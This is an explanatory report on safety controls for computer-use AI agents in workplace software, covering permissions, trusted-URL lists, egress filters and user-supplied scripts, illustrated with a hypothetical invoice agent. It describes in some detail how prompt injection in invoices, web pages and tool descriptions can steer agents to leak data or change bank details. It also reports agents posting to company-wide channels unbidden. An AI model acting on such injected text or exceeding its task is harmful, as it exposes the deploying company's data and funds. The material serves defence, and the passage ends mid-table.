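# Safety controls for computer-use AI agents in productivity software: permissions, trusted-URL lists and user-supplied scripts

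## What is a computer-use agent in office software, and what can go wrong?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that works in a loop, operating a computer by clicking, typing, browsing or running commands. Notion, Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI now offer such agents inside the software where companies keep their documents, mail and customer records. Each agent works in an environment, which is a machine, usually a temporary virtual one, with its own files, programs, passwords and network settings. Companies limit an agent by setting permissions, which are rules that software outside the model enforces on what the agent may read, change or send. They also list the web addresses it may visit, isolate its environment, choose which model runs it, and require a person to approve some of its actions. Notion, a workspace application for documents and databases, is a useful case because the company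 added its agents' abilities one at a time over thirteen months and published notes on each step.

A hypothetical company buys from a few hundred suppliers, and its finance team has built an agent in Notion to process the invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the message and the attached PDF. It runs a script, written by someone on the team, to check that the line items add up to the total. It then searches the web to check that the supplier exists and that its address matches, and updates the supplier's row in a database shared across the company. Hall (2026), in *Notion just launched a brand-new iPhone app called Agents*, reported that Notion was discontinuing its own mail app, so the invoices in this example come through another mail service connected to Notion.

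### The loop

OpenAI sells a computer-use tool to developers, and its guide describes how such an agent works in enough detail to build one from scratch. A person states a goal, such as finding the registered address of a supplier called Harlow Paper. A program called a harness sends the model this goal with a screenshot of the browser or the text of the page. The model returns one or more actions in a fixed format for the harness to carry out. These can be clicks, scrolls, drags, typing, key presses, pauses or fresh screenshots, and each click is specified by its screen coordinates. The harness carries out the actions in the browser and sends back a new screenshot. The model chooses its next action based on that screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model answers the person instead of returning another action. The harness should also stop the loop after a set number of steps or a set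 time. One of OpenAI's sample programs stops after 20 responses from the model, and Notion lets its agents work on a task for up to 24 hours.

The model can act on the computer only through the harness, which can refuse any click, so permissions and approvals belong there. OpenAI tells developers that "the model's request to act is not user permission." The loop is also vulnerable because each new screenshot or page of text joins the same input as the user's goal. Anyone who can write on a page the agent visits can therefore add text to that input.

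### Three ways of acting

Clicking is the slowest way for an agent to get something done, and office agents often have two others.

The software's maker can give the agent built-in functions, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. To record that an invoice is correct, the model selects the function that edits a database row and fills in the row and the new value, and the software makes the change. The agent can also act through connections to other services. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a service to offer its functions to any agent. The invoice agent reads mail through a connection and edits the supplier database through a built-in function. To search the web and run the script, it needs a general computer with a browser and the ability to run code.

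The computer is the hardest of these to limit, because a permission has to specify what it allows or forbids. A request to edit row 214 of the supplier database includes both the action and its target, so an administrator can allow edits to that database and forbid deletions. A click 640 pixels across and 412 down gives only a screen position, and it might open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what the page shows at that moment. Scripts add a further difficulty because, as OpenAI points out, a single script can perform many actions, so a check before it starts will not catch what it does halfway through. OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions inside the runtime, the program that executes the script. There is also no complete list of what a browser can do, since every form and button on every website is a possible action.

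Administrators can still limit the machine as a whole by restricting which files it holds, which accounts its browser is signed in to and which sites it can reach, though these controls are less precise. One of OpenAI's sample environments cannot reach any outside site. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends rules on egress (the traffic that leaves the environment) that allow only the necessary sites. The script that adds up invoice totals would run without a network, but the supplier search has to visit the websites of businesses that the user's company may never have dealt with, and nobody can list those in advance.

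Vendors accept the difficulty because agents can do things with a computer that they cannot do with functions. Many company registers and supplier sites offer only a web page. Office work also produces files. In Anthropic's *Q&A* on its hosted agent service, Liu of Notion compared turning a body of knowledge into a PDF or a slide deck with the coding workflow that already suits agents. But according to Agent Sandbox's *Computer Use*, part of the documentation for a project that supplies isolated desktops to agents, an agent with unrestricted access could get into sensitive internal tools or carry data out.

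### How Notion's agents got a computer

Notion released its first agent on 18 September 2025, with version 3.0. Notion (2025) said in the release notes that the agent could do anything in Notion that its user could, working for more than 20 minutes at a time and across hundreds of pages at once. It made its changes inside Notion but could also read from Slack, Google Drive, GitHub and the web, within the user's own permissions.

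Notion followed with Custom Agents on 24 February 2026. A team builds one for a particular job, and it starts automatically, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a Slack message. These agents connect to Slack, mail and calendars, and through MCP to outside tools such as Linear and HubSpot (Notion, 2026). Early testers had built more than 21,000 of them, and Notion was running 2,800 internally. The invoice agent is of this type, so it runs unattended when an email triggers it.

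On 13 May 2026, Notion version 3.5 introduced Workers, which are programs that customers write and Notion runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other files and systems except where someone has allowed access (Notion, 2026). An agent can call a Worker as a tool. Version 3.6 brought the kit for building Workers to Windows and let agents read a company's staff directory (Notion, *Releases / 3.6*, 2026). Version 3.7, in September, added skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, and let one Custom Agent hand work to others. In October, version 3.8 raised the number of MCP connections above 150.

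Notion added computer use last. An undated trade report, TestingCatalog's *Notion testing custom MCPs, Workers, and Computer Use agents*, had described Notion exploring agents that could use virtual machines, file systems and browser sessions, while most Custom Agent features were still open to only a few organisations. On 19 October 2026, Notion announced in *What's New* that its agents "now have their own computer and browser". The same release brought the 24-hour tasks, a new version of Auto (a router that picks a model for each task) and a "Review for me" mode with safety checks.

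Notion did not specify in that announcement which sites the computer's browser can open, whether files or logins survive from one task to the next, or what the safety checks consist of. As of 24 November 2026, Notion's help page *Custom Agents security features* contained nothing about the computer. Each Custom Agent has a switch for web access. According to Notion's *What are Custom Agents?*, turning it off confines the agent to Notion and the apps its owner has set up. Neither the announcement nor the two help pages confirm that the switch also governs the new browser.

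### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can be in an email, a web page, a PDF or an image, and a human reader may never notice it, for example because it is white on a white background. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines prompt injection in terms of untrusted text that tries to override the AI's existing instructions. Notion's help page compares it to passing the AI a secret note.

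The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the email and the web page as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are only more input, and nothing in the model's design guarantees that the learned weighting will hold, though it usually does.

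Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the command first and the form's contents separately, so that the database interpreted the command before it received any data. A language model has no such separate stage, because it works out what the text means and what to do about it in the same computation.

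Better markers would not entirely solve the problem, because office work often requires an agent to act on what a document says. Suppose an invoice says, "Our bank details have changed, please use the account below." Both honest suppliers and fraudsters write that sentence. The model has to judge who wrote it and whether that person has the authority to change a payment record, and the PDF alone may not contain enough information to tell.

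OpenAI advises developers to treat all third-party content as untrusted, including calendar invitations and the output of other tools, and never to accept text on the screen as permission. Writing that rule into the agent's instructions helps, but the rule is then one more piece of text for the model to process. OpenAI says such instructions complement controls outside the model but do not replace them. When Notion's first agent came out, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist. The second criticism does not quite fit Notion, judging by its current help page, where the company tells customers that "no system offers perfect protection against all attacks".

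Customers cannot retrain the model, so they must rely on other defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work similarly in an issue brief on agent security. Model developers keep working on resistance to prompt injection, while the companies that deploy agents contribute older and more predictable methods, such as sandboxes, monitoring and giving each agent the least access it needs. Notion takes responsibility for "AI Agent safety" and leaves customers to control who has access and which outside content the agent may use.

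### The lethal trifecta

An injected instruction can make an agent steal data if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for this combination. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison applied the idea to Notion in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, one day after the September 2025 release. By then, a researcher had shown that hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's new agent leak a client list.

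The invoice agent has all three risk factors. It can read the private supplier database, it processes invoices that anyone can email, and it has a browser through which it could send data out.

Even an agent that can only look things up on the web can send sensitive data out. This risk is easy to underestimate because the agent's actions may not look like sending. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmission, even before the form is submitted, because the page can read what is typed into its fields. It also counts opening a web address that contains the data, because the server receives the address.

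The agent may have permission for every step in such a theft. The invoice agent is supposed to read the database, open attachments and visit supplier websites. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this as one of the properties that distinguish attacks on agents. Authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none of them is wrong on its own. A permission system that checks requests one at a time will tend to miss such an attack.

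Notion's list of risk factors is similar to Willison's. It includes third-party content, private information and connections to external sources, and adds that agents now complete tasks autonomously. Private information can be stolen without autonomy, but a person supervising the agent might notice the theft.

### Four ways to fail

The trifecta explains how an outsider steals data. Office agents can also fail in other ways, most of which would remain even if an agent were immune to prompt injection. The failures fall into four types: an outsider steers the agent, a colleague gets data through the agent that they could not open themselves, the agent makes a damaging mistake, or someone adds malicious or faulty code.

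An outsider can steer the invoice agent through the invoice or the supplier's website. A hidden instruction to replace a supplier's bank details would divert the next payment. Blocking the agent from sending data out would not prevent this, because no data has to leave the company. Chu also describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Notion's agents keep their memory in ordinary Notion pages and databases, so people can at least inspect it, though they may not think to.

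An agent can leak information between colleagues without any attacker being involved. Notion's personal agent works within the permissions of the person using it, but a Custom Agent has its own permissions. Notion's security page warns that anyone who can use such an agent "might access information through it that they couldn't access directly." Suppose the finance team shares the invoice agent, which can read the accounts mailbox, with the whole company so that staff can check whether a supplier has a valid registration. An employee who asks what a rival department pays its consultants may get an answer. Even people without access to the agent may be able to get information this way, since Notion notes that they can still trigger an agent that responds to messages in a Slack channel they can use. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* advises owners to review what an agent can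 reach before sharing it widely, and to consider whether everyone on the list should see that information. The advice is sound, but it depends on the owner remembering what is in the mailbox.

Mistakes may well be the most common of the four failures, though Notion has published no figures that would settle it. The agent might update the wrong supplier because two have similar names, or click the wrong button because a slow-loading page shifted its layout. It might also find a defunct company in a register and mark a good supplier with the same name as closed. Small mistakes do serious damage when they are repeated at scale or are hard to undo. If an agent can edit hundreds of pages in one run, it can spoil all of them. When Notion launched Custom Agents, before they had a browser, it assured customers that every run was logged and that changes were visible and reversible. That is a real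 protection for a database row, but Notion's version history cannot recall a form that the agent has submitted on someone else's website.

Added code can fail through malice or ordinary error. The script that checks invoice totals came from a colleague, and Notion has not reviewed it. It might depend on a free software library whose new owner has added code that copies every invoice to a distant server. More likely, it reads the European figure 1.250,00 as 1.25. Correct code is more reliable than a model's reasoning because it is deterministic, which is partly why Notion recommends Workers. But incorrect code makes the same error on every invoice, and the agent passes the result on to the database because nothing signals that it is wrong.

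Code that nobody in the company chose to install carries the same risk. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for users of the coding agent Codex, lists malware and vulnerable code among the dangers of letting an agent reach the internet, and OpenAI keeps that access off by default. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* covers another source of outside material, connections to Slack, calendars and external MCP servers. An MCP server gives the agent a written description of each tool it offers, and Notion adds those descriptions to the text the model reads. A malicious server can therefore attempt a prompt injection through a tool description before the agent opens any invoice.

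## Whose permissions does the agent act with?

An agent can do only what its permissions allow, whether it is following a hidden instruction in an invoice, answering a colleague's question or making a mistake. It can act with the permissions of the person using it, those of the person who built it, or its own. This choice determines what each person can access or do through the agent.

### Borrowing from the user

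Notion's personal agent acts with its user's permissions, so an employee who asks it what the consultants earn gets an answer only if they could look up the figure themselves. OpenAI offers the same arrangement for workspace agents, which teams build and share in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, a builder can set a connection to use the "end-user account", so that everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own account. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has an equivalent option called end-user credentials.

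When the agent acts with the permissions of the person asking, colleagues cannot use it to see anything they could not already open. This protects much less against outsiders. If the finance director asks a personal agent to summarise an invoice in which an outsider has hidden an instruction, the agent may follow that instruction with the finance director's access. That access could include payroll, board papers and years of email, none of which the agent needs to summarise the invoice.

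Borrowing a user's permissions also requires a user to be available. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause a run while each person who calls the agent signs in, so agents there generally rely on shared connections. Much of the work happens with nobody present. In Anthropic's *How Notion ships and scales agents with Claude Managed Agents*, Liu said that 90% of Claude's turns in Notion came from automations, which were started by a page, a Slack message or a schedule. The invoice agent starts whenever an email arrives, so it has no user whose permissions it can borrow.

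### Borrowing from the builder, and the confused deputy

Copilot Studio's computer-use tool, which operates a Windows machine with a virtual mouse and keyboard, uses the login of the agent's builder by default. Microsoft describes this setting in its preview documentation as suitable for autonomous agents, but warns that once the builder shares the agent, "anyone using it can act with the original author's access" on that machine.

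OpenAI's counterpart is the agent-owned account, a single connection shared by everyone who runs the agent. The builder can set it up with a personal account or with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. OpenAI recommends the service account. It lets administrators decide which roles may publish agents with shared connections, and warns them that the agent's users may be able to read data or take actions as its creator. For agents used in Slack, OpenAI requires shared connections for every app. It advises anyone who uses a personal account anyway to keep the agent in a trusted channel that contains only company employees.

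Suppose the finance manager builds the invoice agent on their own login and shares it with the company. When a junior buyer asks the agent about another department's consultants, the mail service treats the request as coming from the finance manager, who is allowed to read the relevant messages, so no check fails.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. It occurs when a program has more authority than the person instructing it and uses that authority on their behalf because it does not separate its own rights from theirs. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected billing file. A user without access to that file chose it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

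Prompt injection extends the problem to outsiders. The person who emails the invoice has no account with the company, but if their injection works, they act with the finance manager's rights.

Copilot Studio lets agents use either their builders' or their users' credentials by default, but administrators can forbid builders' credentials. The ban takes effect immediately, and every existing agent it covers starts prompting its users to sign in. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background then fail, because each tool call needs a live person's login. A company with an agent like the invoice one would have to exempt it from the ban or stop using it.

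### Rights of its own

Some agents have their own identity, separate from any employee's. Salesforce runs each of its Service Agents as a dedicated user with its own profile and permission sets, regardless of who is using the agent. An administrator can limit that user to the records it needs, which is hard to do with a login that a manager also uses. Notion's Custom Agents also have their own permissions and inherit none from their creator or users.

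An agent with its own permissions can still be a confused deputy, but someone has at least chosen how much authority it has. Notion presents users' indirect access to restricted pages as a benefit. In its example, a finance team builds an agent called BudgetBot, gives it access to private budget pages and shares it with department leads. The leads can then ask it for anything from a summary to the full text of documents they cannot open. If BudgetBot can edit those pages, its users can have it edit them too.

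That is useful when the finance team intends it, but it can surprise people. Someone who loses access to a private page can still ask BudgetBot what the page contains. If a database shows each employee only certain rows, the agent still answers from all the rows it can access. In principle, software could limit answers to information that both the agent and the asker are allowed to see. That would suit BudgetBot, but when an incoming invoice triggers an agent automatically, there is no asker whose permissions can be checked.

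### Notion's rules in detail

A new Custom Agent has access to almost nothing. In *How we built security into Custom Agents*, Keenan and Brackett contrast this with personal assistants that start with broad access and depend on written safety instructions. Those instructions can disappear when the software compresses a long conversation to fit the model's input. Permissions are outside the conversation, so compression cannot affect them.

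The builder adds pages and databases individually and chooses whether the agent may view, comment on or edit each one. To let an agent view a page, builders must be able to view it themselves, and to let it comment or edit, they need full access to that page. One setting lets the agent view all pages shared with the whole workspace, but it is off by default and comes with a warning. Linking to a page in the agent's instructions does not give the agent access to it. Since version 3.8, in October 2026, database owners have also been able to set which columns each person or agent may view or edit. Notion gives the example of a support agent that uses customer accounts without seeing restricted data.

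Notion keeps a separate list of who may use the agent. Even people with the lowest level of access can read its instructions and settings, so the instructions are a bad place for confidential information. Editors can read every chat that colleagues have had with the agent. Staff who ask an HR agent about sick leave may not expect this. Before a builder shares an agent, Notion warns them about any access it has to private pages, mail, calendars, outside services or workspace-wide pages, and asks them to confirm.

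Administrators should check who can create agents. During the beta, only workspace owners could by default. According to the current help page, the default is now everyone in the workspace, though administrators on the Enterprise plan can restrict this.

A Notion Custom Agent uses a person's permissions when it connects to another service. For example, someone must authorise their own Slack account before the agent can enter a private channel. Notion prevents other editors of the agent from using that account to open more channels. Only the person who made the connection can add channels or raise its access from reading to replying. Other editors can remove the connection, but to change it they must set it up again themselves. Copying the agent does not bypass these restrictions because, according to Notion, the copy has no tool connections and keeps only the pages that the person copying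 it can open.

Notion also stops some agents after people leave. An agent keeps running only while at least one of its editors has access to each resource it uses. This check covers only editors, so one editor with access to a resource is enough to meet it for all the agent's users. According to the beta documentation, an agent with no owner also stops after seven days. A page owner can act sooner by removing the agent from the page's share menu, where agents appear next to people, and doesn't need access to the agent to do this.

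Triggers follow looser rules than chats. A guest from another company cannot chat with a Custom Agent, but a guest who can edit a page the agent monitors can start a run by editing it, and the agent then reads what the guest wrote.

The same choice of identity applies to outside programs that communicate with Notion's agents. A program using a Notion personal access token acts as the user who holds the token. A program using a connection token can reach only the Custom Agents that someone has shared with that connection, and cannot reach anyone's personal agent.

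### The posts to #general

Notion tightened these rules during an alpha test with its own staff and some customers. Keenan and Brackett report that the early internal versions encouraged users to grant too much access. People gave agents broad permission to write in Slack, and on several occasions an agent posted to #general, the company-wide channel with hundreds of members. The model didn't need to look up the channel, because every Slack workspace has a #general.

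No attacker was involved, and the agents stayed within their permissions. Their users wanted an agent that could reply in a thread, but the closest available permission let it write anywhere. Notion responded by adding a "read and reply" permission, which lets an agent reply only in threads where someone has triggered it. Keenan and Brackett do not say how often agents posted to the wrong place before or after the change, but the new permission makes that mistake impossible instead of relying on the model to avoid it.

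Notion could add the permission because it had built the Slack connection itself. For a connection through MCP, the customer chooses which tools the agent may use and whether it must ask first, but cannot limit a tool to particular resources. An agent with a messaging tool can therefore post to any channel the tool reaches. The same setting caused the trouble in Slack. MCP servers may label their tools "read-only" or "destructive", but Notion has not checked those labels on the custom servers customers add.

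OpenAI partly addresses this by letting builders describe an agent's limits in ordinary language, such as sending email only to addresses at one domain or reading only one Google document. The software turns the description into a rule, and the builder reviews it before it takes effect. Administrators can set similar limits for the whole workspace. These rules restrict the agent's requests but don't filter the results. In OpenAI's example, a rule stops an agent from searching mail for the word "confidential", but a permitted search can still return a message that contains it.

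### A browser that is signed in

Permissions on a Notion page work because Notion's software checks them before anything changes. Notion cannot enforce such checks on another company's website. That website recognises a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request, and allows whatever that user's account may do.

Suppose the invoice agent's browser is signed in to the company's account at an office-supplies shop so that it can download invoices. The same account can place orders and change the delivery address. Even if the finance team made every Notion page view-only for the agent, the agent could still do both.

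Vendors handle logins differently. ChatGPT's agent pauses so the user can take over and sign in, and OpenAI says it captures no screenshots during that time, which helps protect the password. The cookies then persist between sessions, as in an ordinary browser, so the agent may still be logged in when a later task takes it to a page written by a stranger. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes ChatGPT filling out forms on sites where the user has already signed in. Copilot Studio can store a username and password for a particular site and enter them when the sign-in page appears.

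Microsoft advises customers to use a dedicated machine for computer use, and an account on it with only the rights the task needs. The same advice makes sense for website accounts, where the site can enforce the limit. For example, a supplier portal might offer a read-only login that the agent can use. If a site such as a shop gives everyone the same kind of account, keeping the agent signed out is safer. Notion has not documented whether its agents' browser can sign in to websites, or whose accounts it would use.

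### When one agent calls another

When one Custom Agent hands work to another, the second agent, or sub-agent, uses its own access. The caller gains no permissions, but it receives the sub-agent's answer, which may contain things the caller could not open. If the invoice agent can call a contracts agent, it can ask what a supplier charges and get the contract's terms back. This is the same situation as with BudgetBot, except that a hidden instruction in an invoice can now prompt the question. An administrator working out what the invoice agent can reach has to include whatever its sub-agents can read.

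Notion advises builders to give each sub-agent only the access it needs, and to write in the caller's instructions what each one should send back. The software enforces the access limits, but what a sub-agent sends back depends on a model following the instructions. Notion's help pages do not say whether the warning before sharing an agent accounts for its sub-agents' access.

Dividing the work can also make it safer. Liu told Anthropic that Notion had made separate Claude agents to investigate, plan and build, each with its own permissions. A few people manage the review agent, while many can manage the investigator. The finance team could give web access to a search agent that cannot open the supplier database, and keep the invoice agent off the web. A hidden instruction on a supplier's website would then reach an agent with access to little private data. Some risk would remain, because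 the invoice agent reads whatever the search agent sends back. An injected instruction in that reply could make the invoice agent put private data into its next question to the search agent.

### Testing for permissions that a task does not need

Notion's alpha test suggests that people grant agents too many permissions when the software makes it easy, but Notion published no measurements. Research on coding agents offers a way to check. These agents read rule files to learn a software project's conventions, and an attacker who can change these files can add their own demands. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the permissions that the rule file requests.

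In the running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine before finishing. A language model translates the upload into three permissions: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the machine. Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox that allows all three. It then repeats the task once for each permission, with only that permission removed and the same starting point and rule file. If the code passes the same tests with and without a permission, the task did not need it.

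Let Y be the result of the full run and Y₋ₚ the result without permission p. Let A(C) and A(C₋ₚ) be the sets of operations that the two sandboxes allow. Then p is unnecessary for the task if

Pass(Y) ∧ Pass(Y₋ₚ) ∧ A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C)

The last condition means that removing p must reduce what the agent can do. If the agent loses permission to read one file but can still read the whole folder, a successful run doesn't show whether the task needs that file. Testing a rule file with n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

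Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the test and 3 of the 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. The perfect detection rate is partly due to the choice of task. In every run, the same model, GPT-5.5, was asked to rename the same function. This requires no network access or passwords, so almost anything an attacker would want counts as unnecessary. A task that legitimately sends files somewhere would be a harder test. The study also covers only what rule files request, not what administrators of office software grant.

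A finance team could still use this method by setting up a test copy of the invoice agent and the supplier database, removing one permission, and running last month's invoices through it. If the results are still correct, the permission can probably be removed. Shi and colleagues describe two ways this kind of test can mislead. When two tools do the same job, each looks unnecessary while the other is available, but removing both breaks the task. A failed run also doesn't prove that the permission was needed, since the agent may have failed for another reason. In office work, the test can also miss rare cases, such as a credit note that arrives once a quarter and isn't among last month's invoices.

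Even after unnecessary permissions are removed, an attacker can use the ones the task needs. The invoice agent has to edit the supplier database, which is what a fraudster wants it to do. Progent, a system by Tianneng Shi and others, addresses this by regulating an agent's tool calls through policies, much as OpenAI's rules for connections do. A policy for a single invoice might allow only one edit, to one supplier's registration status. But if the software takes the supplier's name from the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses which row the agent may change.

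### Permissions for the invoice agent

The invoice agent should have its own permissions, since it runs unattended and a manager's login would give it far too much access. It needs to view the columns for suppliers' names, addresses and registration numbers, and to edit the columns for registration status and the latest invoice. It should have no access to the bank details, a restriction that protects against payment fraud better than any instruction in its prompt. If the agent receives a forged notice of a new account, it can't change the payment record, and a member of staff has to make that change.

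Access to the accounts mailbox is harder to limit because the mailbox also contains correspondence about pay and contracts. The company could have suppliers send invoices to a separate address and connect the agent only to that mailbox. Scripts need the same care because any password stored for one is another way into the company's systems.

Staff who want to check a supplier's registration should get a second agent that can view only the name and status columns. The invoice agent stays with the finance team. At least two people there should be editors with access to everything it uses, so that it keeps working if one of them leaves. If it reports problems in Slack, "read and reply" permission is enough for it to answer in a thread. Its browser should not be signed in to anything.

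An attacker who takes over the agent can still read supplier names and addresses, and any invoices in the new mailbox. They can also make the agent mark a fake company as registered, and a person approving payments may believe it. Because the agent has to look suppliers up, it can still open web pages, including ones the attacker controls.

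## How does a trusted-URL list work?

The finance team cannot keep the invoice agent off the web, but it can limit which addresses the agent deals with. A trusted-URL list, also called an allowlist, is a list of addresses or domains that software checks before it lets something through. What the list controls depends on the product. Salesforce's list controls which links an agent's answers may contain, while Microsoft Copilot Studio's controls where the agent may click and type. Other lists control which pages the browser can open, or which servers anything on the machine can contact.

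Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to leak a supplier's name by adding it to a web address and opening that address. A list that covers links in answers has no effect, because the address never appears in an answer. Copilot Studio's list blocks only what the agent tries to do on the page, so the page still opens and the name leaks. A browser list prevents the visit, but not a request the agent makes from a script. A list that covers all the machine's network traffic stops the request in both cases.

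### Links in the agent's answers

Salesforce's web app checks an agent's answer just before displaying it and replaces every URL that is not on the customer's Trusted URLs list with the text URL_REDACTED, according to *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, an analysis by the security company PromptArmor.

Removing untrusted URLs from the agent's answer prevents some leaks that need no click. When a browser displays an answer that contains an image, it automatically sends a request to the image's address. If an injected instruction has led the agent to put customer data in that address, the request carries the data to the attacker's server. If Salesforce removes the address first, the browser doesn't make the request. Redaction also removes links to fake login pages.

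Since 8 September 2025, administrators have had to approve external addresses for Salesforce's Agentforce agents in advance, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Agentforce Coworker, a newer product in beta, takes the same approach. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to add Google Drive's address to the trusted-URL list if they have connected it, because Coworker redacts addresses by default.

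The Trusted URLs list also has an older use, which is to control what a browser may load inside Salesforce pages. According to Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite*, the technical reference for the list's entries, each entry sets what the browser may load from that address, such as images, fonts or embedded frames. An entry can also give a site access to the user's camera and microphone. Each entry must grant at least one of these permissions, so an administrator who only wants the agent to link to a site has to allow something else as well. PromptArmor recommends leaving images off unless the company needs them. Salesforce adds its own addresses to these browser rules and updates them regularly, so the customer's entries are not the complete list.

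The software checks only the agent's answer, so it does not affect what the agent does through its tools. For example, an agent could email a customer record to a stranger without displaying a URL. PromptArmor suggests requiring human approval for tool calls.

Glean, which makes workplace search software, has a similar control called *Untrusted URL monitoring*. Administrators can either redact unlisted addresses or only log them for review. They can also exempt links that a trusted tool returned, on the reasoning that the model did not make them up. That should reduce false alarms, but a tool that searches mail will also return links from strangers.

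### Actions on a page, but not visits to it

By default, a computer-use agent in Copilot Studio can work on any website and in any desktop application. Its builder can turn on access control and list the websites and applications it may use. The list blocks actions on other websites, but Microsoft warns that it "doesn't stop the model from opening them."

In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The model can still use Edge's search bar to open Bing, presumably because typing there counts as an action in Edge. Once Bing is open, any attempt to click or type on the page fails.

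A trusted-URL list stops the agent from ordering goods or filling in a form on an unlisted site. But the site's server still receives the address, and the model still reads the page in its next screenshot. If the page contains an injected instruction, the agent might follow it on a listed site.

Microsoft published this warning while the tool was in preview. Lazrek (2026) announced the full release on 13 May in *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*, and nine days later the agency Digital Applied (2026) still quoted the warning from Microsoft's documentation. When the preview began, Microsoft had promised more broadly that a run would stop automatically if the agent attempted to go outside the list. An administrator could easily take that to mean the agent never reaches an unlisted site. The documentation is the safer guide because it distinguishes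 opening a page from acting on it.

### Pages the browser opens

Microsoft recommends a separate list in the browser to restrict visits as well. An administrator can set this list as an Edge policy through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing devices, and apply it only to the machines that run agents. According to Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*, the cloud PCs that Microsoft manages for these agents are already enrolled in Intune. Copilot Studio logs the websites each run uses, so a company could build its list from the logs of a few weeks of ordinary work.

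Some products combine the two kinds of control. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, has agents that work through a browser extension. ServiceNow's *Configure allowed websites for adaptive desktop actions* explains how an administrator can list the sites these agents may open and work on. The default is a single asterisk, which allows every site. Microsoft also lets administrators specify allowed websites for Researcher with Computer Use, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that browses on a virtual computer.

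A browser can check the whole address because it has the address before it encrypts the request. But a browser policy doesn't cover other programs, so an agent with a command line can get around the policy by running a script that contacts a server directly. ServiceNow's agents can't do this because they cannot reach anything outside the browser.

### Traffic that leaves the machine

Egress lists cover the browser, scripts and any other program on the machine. A proxy or firewall receives each request and forwards it only if the destination is on the list.

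This filter usually has less information than a browser does, because encryption hides the page address and the contents of the request. The filter can normally read only the server's name, so it cannot distinguish a supplier's price list from an upload form on the same site. Some filters can decrypt the traffic to inspect it. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes this as an extra setting for the firewall around GitHub's automated coding agents.

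The most detailed public documentation of such lists covers coding agents, which run in the cloud and often need to download software. OpenAI's Codex blocks internet access by default, but only after the setup scripts have run. A user who turns access on can start from an empty list, use a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow every domain. The preset contains about 70 domains, mostly sources of code and software packages, and the user can add others. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a warning label on this settings screen. OpenAI applies the label to features whose risks the industry has not fully addressed.

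Codex can also restrict the types of request an agent makes. With this option on, it allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which fetch a page or ask for information about it. It blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE, the usual ways of submitting a form, uploading a file or changing something on a server. The agent can then read a company register but cannot use a search form that relies on POST. It can still send data out by including it in the address of a GET request.

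Claude Code gives each cloud environment one of four access levels, which Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* originally called None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Trusted, the default, allows a long list of package libraries, code hosts and cloud services. Full allows every domain, and Custom uses the customer's own list, with or without the default list. By December 2026, Anthropic was calling the default level "Limited", which is a better name because listing a site does not make its contents safe.

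Even the None setting leaves some routes open. Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's own servers, and any MCP connections the user has enabled run through those servers instead of the environment's network. GitHub traffic goes through a separate proxy with its own rules, such as letting the agent push code only to the branch it is working on. An administrator who wants to cut off an outside service therefore has to remove its connection as well as its domain.

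According to its July 2026 documentation, Anthropic offered no organisation-wide list. An administrator could create an environment for everyone, but members could still choose one they had created themselves, which might have wider access.

Other coding agents start with fewer restrictions. Cursor gives its cloud agent internet access by default and leaves customers to restrict which domains the agent can reach. Cursor warns that the agent runs all its commands without asking, so a prompt injection could trick it into uploading code to a malicious site.

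### What counts as a match

The effect of a trusted-URL list depends partly on how the software compares an address with each entry. In the address `portal.harlowpaper.example/invoices?id=214`, the part before the first slash is the domain name. The path, `/invoices`, identifies a page, and the query after the question mark passes extra information to the server. `portal` is a subdomain of `harlowpaper.example`. Whoever registers a domain controls all its subdomains, so the end of the domain name shows who owns the site.

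Suppose the finance team writes a list with three entries:

- `vat.example/check`, an exact address
- `register.example`, a domain with all its pages
- `*.harlowpaper.example`, a wildcard entry, in which the asterisk stands for any subdomain

Under strict rules, the software would treat four test addresses as follows.

| Address the agent requests | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `register.example/company/0214` | Yes | The domain matches, and the entry covers every page on it. |
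| `vat.example/check?number=214` | No | The query makes it a different address from the exact one on the list. |
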